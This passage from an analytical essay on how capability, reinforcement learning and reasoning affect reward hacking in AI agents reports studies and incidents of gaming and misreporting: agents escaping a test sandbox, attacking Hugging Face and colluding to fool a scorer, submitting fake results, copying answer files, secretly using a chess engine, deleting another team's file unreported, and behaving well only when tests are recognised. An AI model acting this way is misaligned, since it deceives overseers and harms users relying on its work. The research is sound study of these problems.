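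If she foresees the second exchange, she will refuse the first, which protects her from the trader but still leaves her with the 100. To get the 120, she has to restrict her later choices or change her preferences. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to change its preferences before anyone exploited it. Evolution and markets, by contrast, mostly remove weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting.

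This argument applies only to short-sightedness that makes an agent inconsistent. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.5 per day is extremely impatient, but it never reverses a plan, so the trader can't make money from it in this way. It also has no reason to raise its discount factor, because it would then wait for rewards it now considers not worth the wait. Even the present-biased agent would reform only partly. As with self-binding, she would gladly become patient from tomorrow, but she would take today's 100 first.

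### Where the objective ends

An agent whose goals stop at the end of the episode can be as consistent as one with longer-term goals. A model whose only goal is a high score in each episode may behave exactly like one with plans for next year, as long as scoring well now serves those plans. The two would then get the same rewards, so training would have no basis for favouring either. The training procedure neither requires nor prevents goals that extend past the episode.

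A more capable model can make longer plans within the episode, including longer plans to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a July 2026 incident that would be hard to blame on poor planning. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

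But greater capability can also reduce cheating without changing a model's goal, because honest work becomes a better way to get a high score. Suppose a model's only goal is to pass, and a shortcut passes 70 percent of the time. If the model's honest work would pass 50 percent of the time on short tasks and 10 percent on long ones, it takes the shortcut on both. A stronger model with the same goal, whose honest work passes 90 percent of the time on short tasks and 30 percent on long ones, cheats only on the long tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the cheating rate falls from 100 to 50 percent. On a benchmark with only long tasks, it stays at 100 percent.

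### Four meanings of capability

Researchers who call one model more capable than another may mean that it has more parameters, reasons more before it acts, has had more reinforcement learning, or scores higher on a general benchmark. Users can often adjust the amount of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it larger. The benchmark score results from the other three and from the training data. A new flagship model usually differs from its predecessor in all four respects, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference changed its behaviour.

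*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a general benchmark score. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The reference versions of these two were about 1,500 and 110,000 lines long. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping rows, while a hidden test would require both in one query. The reward-hacking gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

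Almost every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but even the strongest models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, an established multiple-choice exam, and it grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. A gap of 100 points means that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. However, program length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

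Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, which is a broader definition than the one used here. One agent, asked for a compiler, clearly did exploit the tests by writing a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the parts of a large program work together will also have a gap. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps because they are better engineers, whether or not they are less willing to cheat.

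Greater capability seems to increase myopic behaviour when honest work can't succeed. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

The two results are compatible if models tend to take whichever route is more likely to pass. Greater capability makes honest work more likely to pass in Zhao and colleagues' tasks, but on an impossible task it can only make cheating more likely to pass. Both trends could occur without any change in how far ahead a model's goals extend. Rogero also reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked.

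### The effect of reinforcement learning

Cheating is more clearly linked to reinforcement learning than to general benchmark scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer made the second model by training the first further in reasoning, including with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

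The researchers tested the models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service agent could protect its rating by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In another, the model had to process several files, one of which was empty, and could pass a crude check by inventing a summary of the missing article.

In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other models trained with reinforcement learning. On average, exploitation rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the rise may be larger in coding settings because much of the training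 used coding tasks.

Some of the increase probably reflects a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater willingness. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, and sometimes didn't get far enough to cheat. The later models also more often wrote in their reasoning about opportunities to cheat, but the earlier ones may have noticed the same opportunities without mentioning them.

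In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a larger difference between two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 percent. Thaman notes that everything after the initial training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Each model also attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the 0.6 percent comes from very few shortcuts.

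In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its performance. It read the program that checked submissions, inferred that the program never opened the model file, and submitted invented results with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 percent of the exploits. These cases look less like akrasia than o3's did, because a model that presents a shortcut as sensible time management is not condemning its own action.

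Some shortcuts only saved effort. OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It instead found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task properly. Across the benchmark, closing such loopholes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88 percent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. The agents could often do the honest work they had skipped, so simply comparing the chance of passing honestly with the chance of passing by a shortcut can't explain why they skipped it.

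Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that cheats. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developer also uses reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. But Thaman found that models that almost never took shortcuts on those tasks did so more often on harder versions. This suggests that commercial developers' training against cheating works only while the model can still solve the task honestly.

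### More time to reason

More reasoning before acting has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited their instructions more at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models exploited theirs at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting.

More reasoning could reduce cheating or increase it. Reflection may stop a model that cheats on impulse, but it helps a model that cheats deliberately find a way. In a setting where the model could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, extra reasoning made the Claude models cheat less and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

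Letting agents revise their programs repeatedly didn't reliably help in *SpecBench* either, where Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps persisted and often grew. Once a program passes nearly all the visible tests, further fixes aimed at those tests may not improve the parts they don't check. Thinking steps helped the Sokoban agent because it was rewarded for finishing the puzzle, so a better plan for earning the reward was also a better solution.

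### Cheating on tasks that take hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. It ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project. No combination solved more than 30 percent.

In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the scoring program or opening a solution file. In 10.2 percent, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of those 132 submissions earned any reward. Desai and colleagues had designed several layers of defence and had used another agent to look for ways to cheat on each project before accepting it. Their audit could miss exploits that left no trace, so they treat these rates as lower bounds.

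An agent that wanted to pass and knew how good the defences were would have done better to keep working honestly. These attempts to cheat therefore look like planning errors, or habits from training environments with weaker checks. But the agents may not have lost much, because most honest attempts failed too.

Among the models with 200 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed in a bypass in 26.0 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. All three were among the leading models at the time, so general capability probably doesn't explain the fiftyfold gap between the highest and lowest rates. The software around the model may also affect how often it cheats. In a smaller set of failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified, reward hacking accounted for 24 percent of GPT-5.5's failures in OpenAI's own coding program and 57 percent in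 a neutral one.

### Larger models and incoherent errors

If Omohundro's argument applied to today's models, larger ones should behave more coherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues examined this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and splitting their errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which doesn't. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that fails differently each time has high variance. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

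A model can become more incoherent by this measure even as its bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model's error consists of 9 units of bias and 3 of variance, and a larger model's consists of 1 unit of each. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25 to 50 percent, although the larger model's total error is one sixth of the small model's.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several other settings. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the best solution of a mathematical problem. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

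Desai and colleagues also saw behaviour deteriorate in long runs. Agents often repeated exactly the same action many times, in one case 877 times in a row. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 41.9 percent in runs with the least repetition to 3.2 percent in those with the most. The repetition may not have caused the failures, since an agent may repeat itself because it is already stuck.

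These results are evidence against the idea that scale alone makes a model consistent, as is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' choices fit a hyperbola better. The results don't refute Omohundro, who was writing about systems that can modify themselves. Incoherence is also different from myopia. A model that fails at random may lose a large later reward without having chosen a nearer one, so reducing its variance would make it more reliable but leave its goals as short-sighted as before.

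### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than most of their competitors. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

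| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's page gives the rates for the two OpenAI models and the two Gemini 4 models, and Faisal reports the others. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to that of either the best OpenAI models or Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

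At two of these companies, the newer models in the table cheat less than the older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and both Gemini 4 models cheat far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. For OpenAI, the nearest comparison comes from a different test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of its cybersecurity runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Those tasks probably tempted the models in different ways from Gray Swan's, so the drop to about 1 percent is not a reliable measure of improvement.

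OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the models that cheated most in *SWE-Marathon*, but the company's newest models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's ranking. A company can apparently change how often its models cheat within a few generations, which makes it difficult to attribute the change to capability in general.

### What a low rate can mean

A model might cheat less because its goals extend further into the future. It would then refuse a shortcut because of later harm, such as a user relying on a program that doesn't work. To test this, a researcher would have to offer the model a new kind of shortcut that it had no reason to think anyone could detect, and vary the later harm. Gray Swan's overall rates don't provide that comparison.

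Training against cheating is a simpler explanation. If a model has learned to avoid only the exploits its developers penalised, it should cheat more often when the tasks are harder or the shortcuts less familiar. Thaman's results on harder tasks fit this prediction, but they come from older models.

A model could also behave well because it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being evaluated. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never cheats on those, but cheats 8 percent of the time when it thinks the work is real. A tester would measure a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, a tenth of the rate in actual use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model may still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

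The wording of the rules can also make a large difference. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program in a test of its "ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games and won 19. After Hoang added a rule defining the model's own ability as what it could work out for itself, the model used the engine in none of 5 games.

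Hoang suggests that the model may reasonably have counted its tools as part of its ability. If so, the original behaviour was a misunderstanding, but this does not explain why the model never mentioned the engine. A reward-seeking model would also have stopped using the engine, because the definition made clear what the tester wanted to measure. Five games are too few to show that the behaviour had disappeared, since a model that still used the engine in 40 percent of games would have about an 8 percent chance of not using it in any of the five.

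Good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to another, and newer models don't improve on every test. The UK institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

### Reasoning past the episode

Some models consider what happens after the episode. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons, without being prompted to, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

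This kind of reasoning requires an unusual self-model, because the model has to predict both its own behaviour and how training will change its successors. Suppose cheating would raise its reward by 0.4 now but make later versions 10 percentage points more likely to cheat on each of 1,000 tasks. If the model values honest work on each of those tasks at 0.01, it would lose 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1 by cheating, which is more than the 0.4 it would gain, so it works honestly. If it wrongly predicts an increase of only 1 percentage point, it expects to lose 0.1, so it cheats. That choice is myopic by the model's own standards, and a more accurate forecast would correct it.

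A single episode usually changes a model very little, so a model that considers each episode separately has almost no reason to hold back. A model has a much stronger reason if it expects to make the same choice in thousands of similar episodes and treats them as one decision, much as Ainslie's drinker treats tonight's drink as a test case.

GLM-5.3 reasoned about its future training only occasionally, and a model can write about that training without acting on it. A clearer test would give the model the same tasks with and without information that training will use the results, and see whether its choices change. Apollo also warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model with goals its developers would object to could use its foresight to behave perfectly throughout training, and would also have a very low cheating rate.
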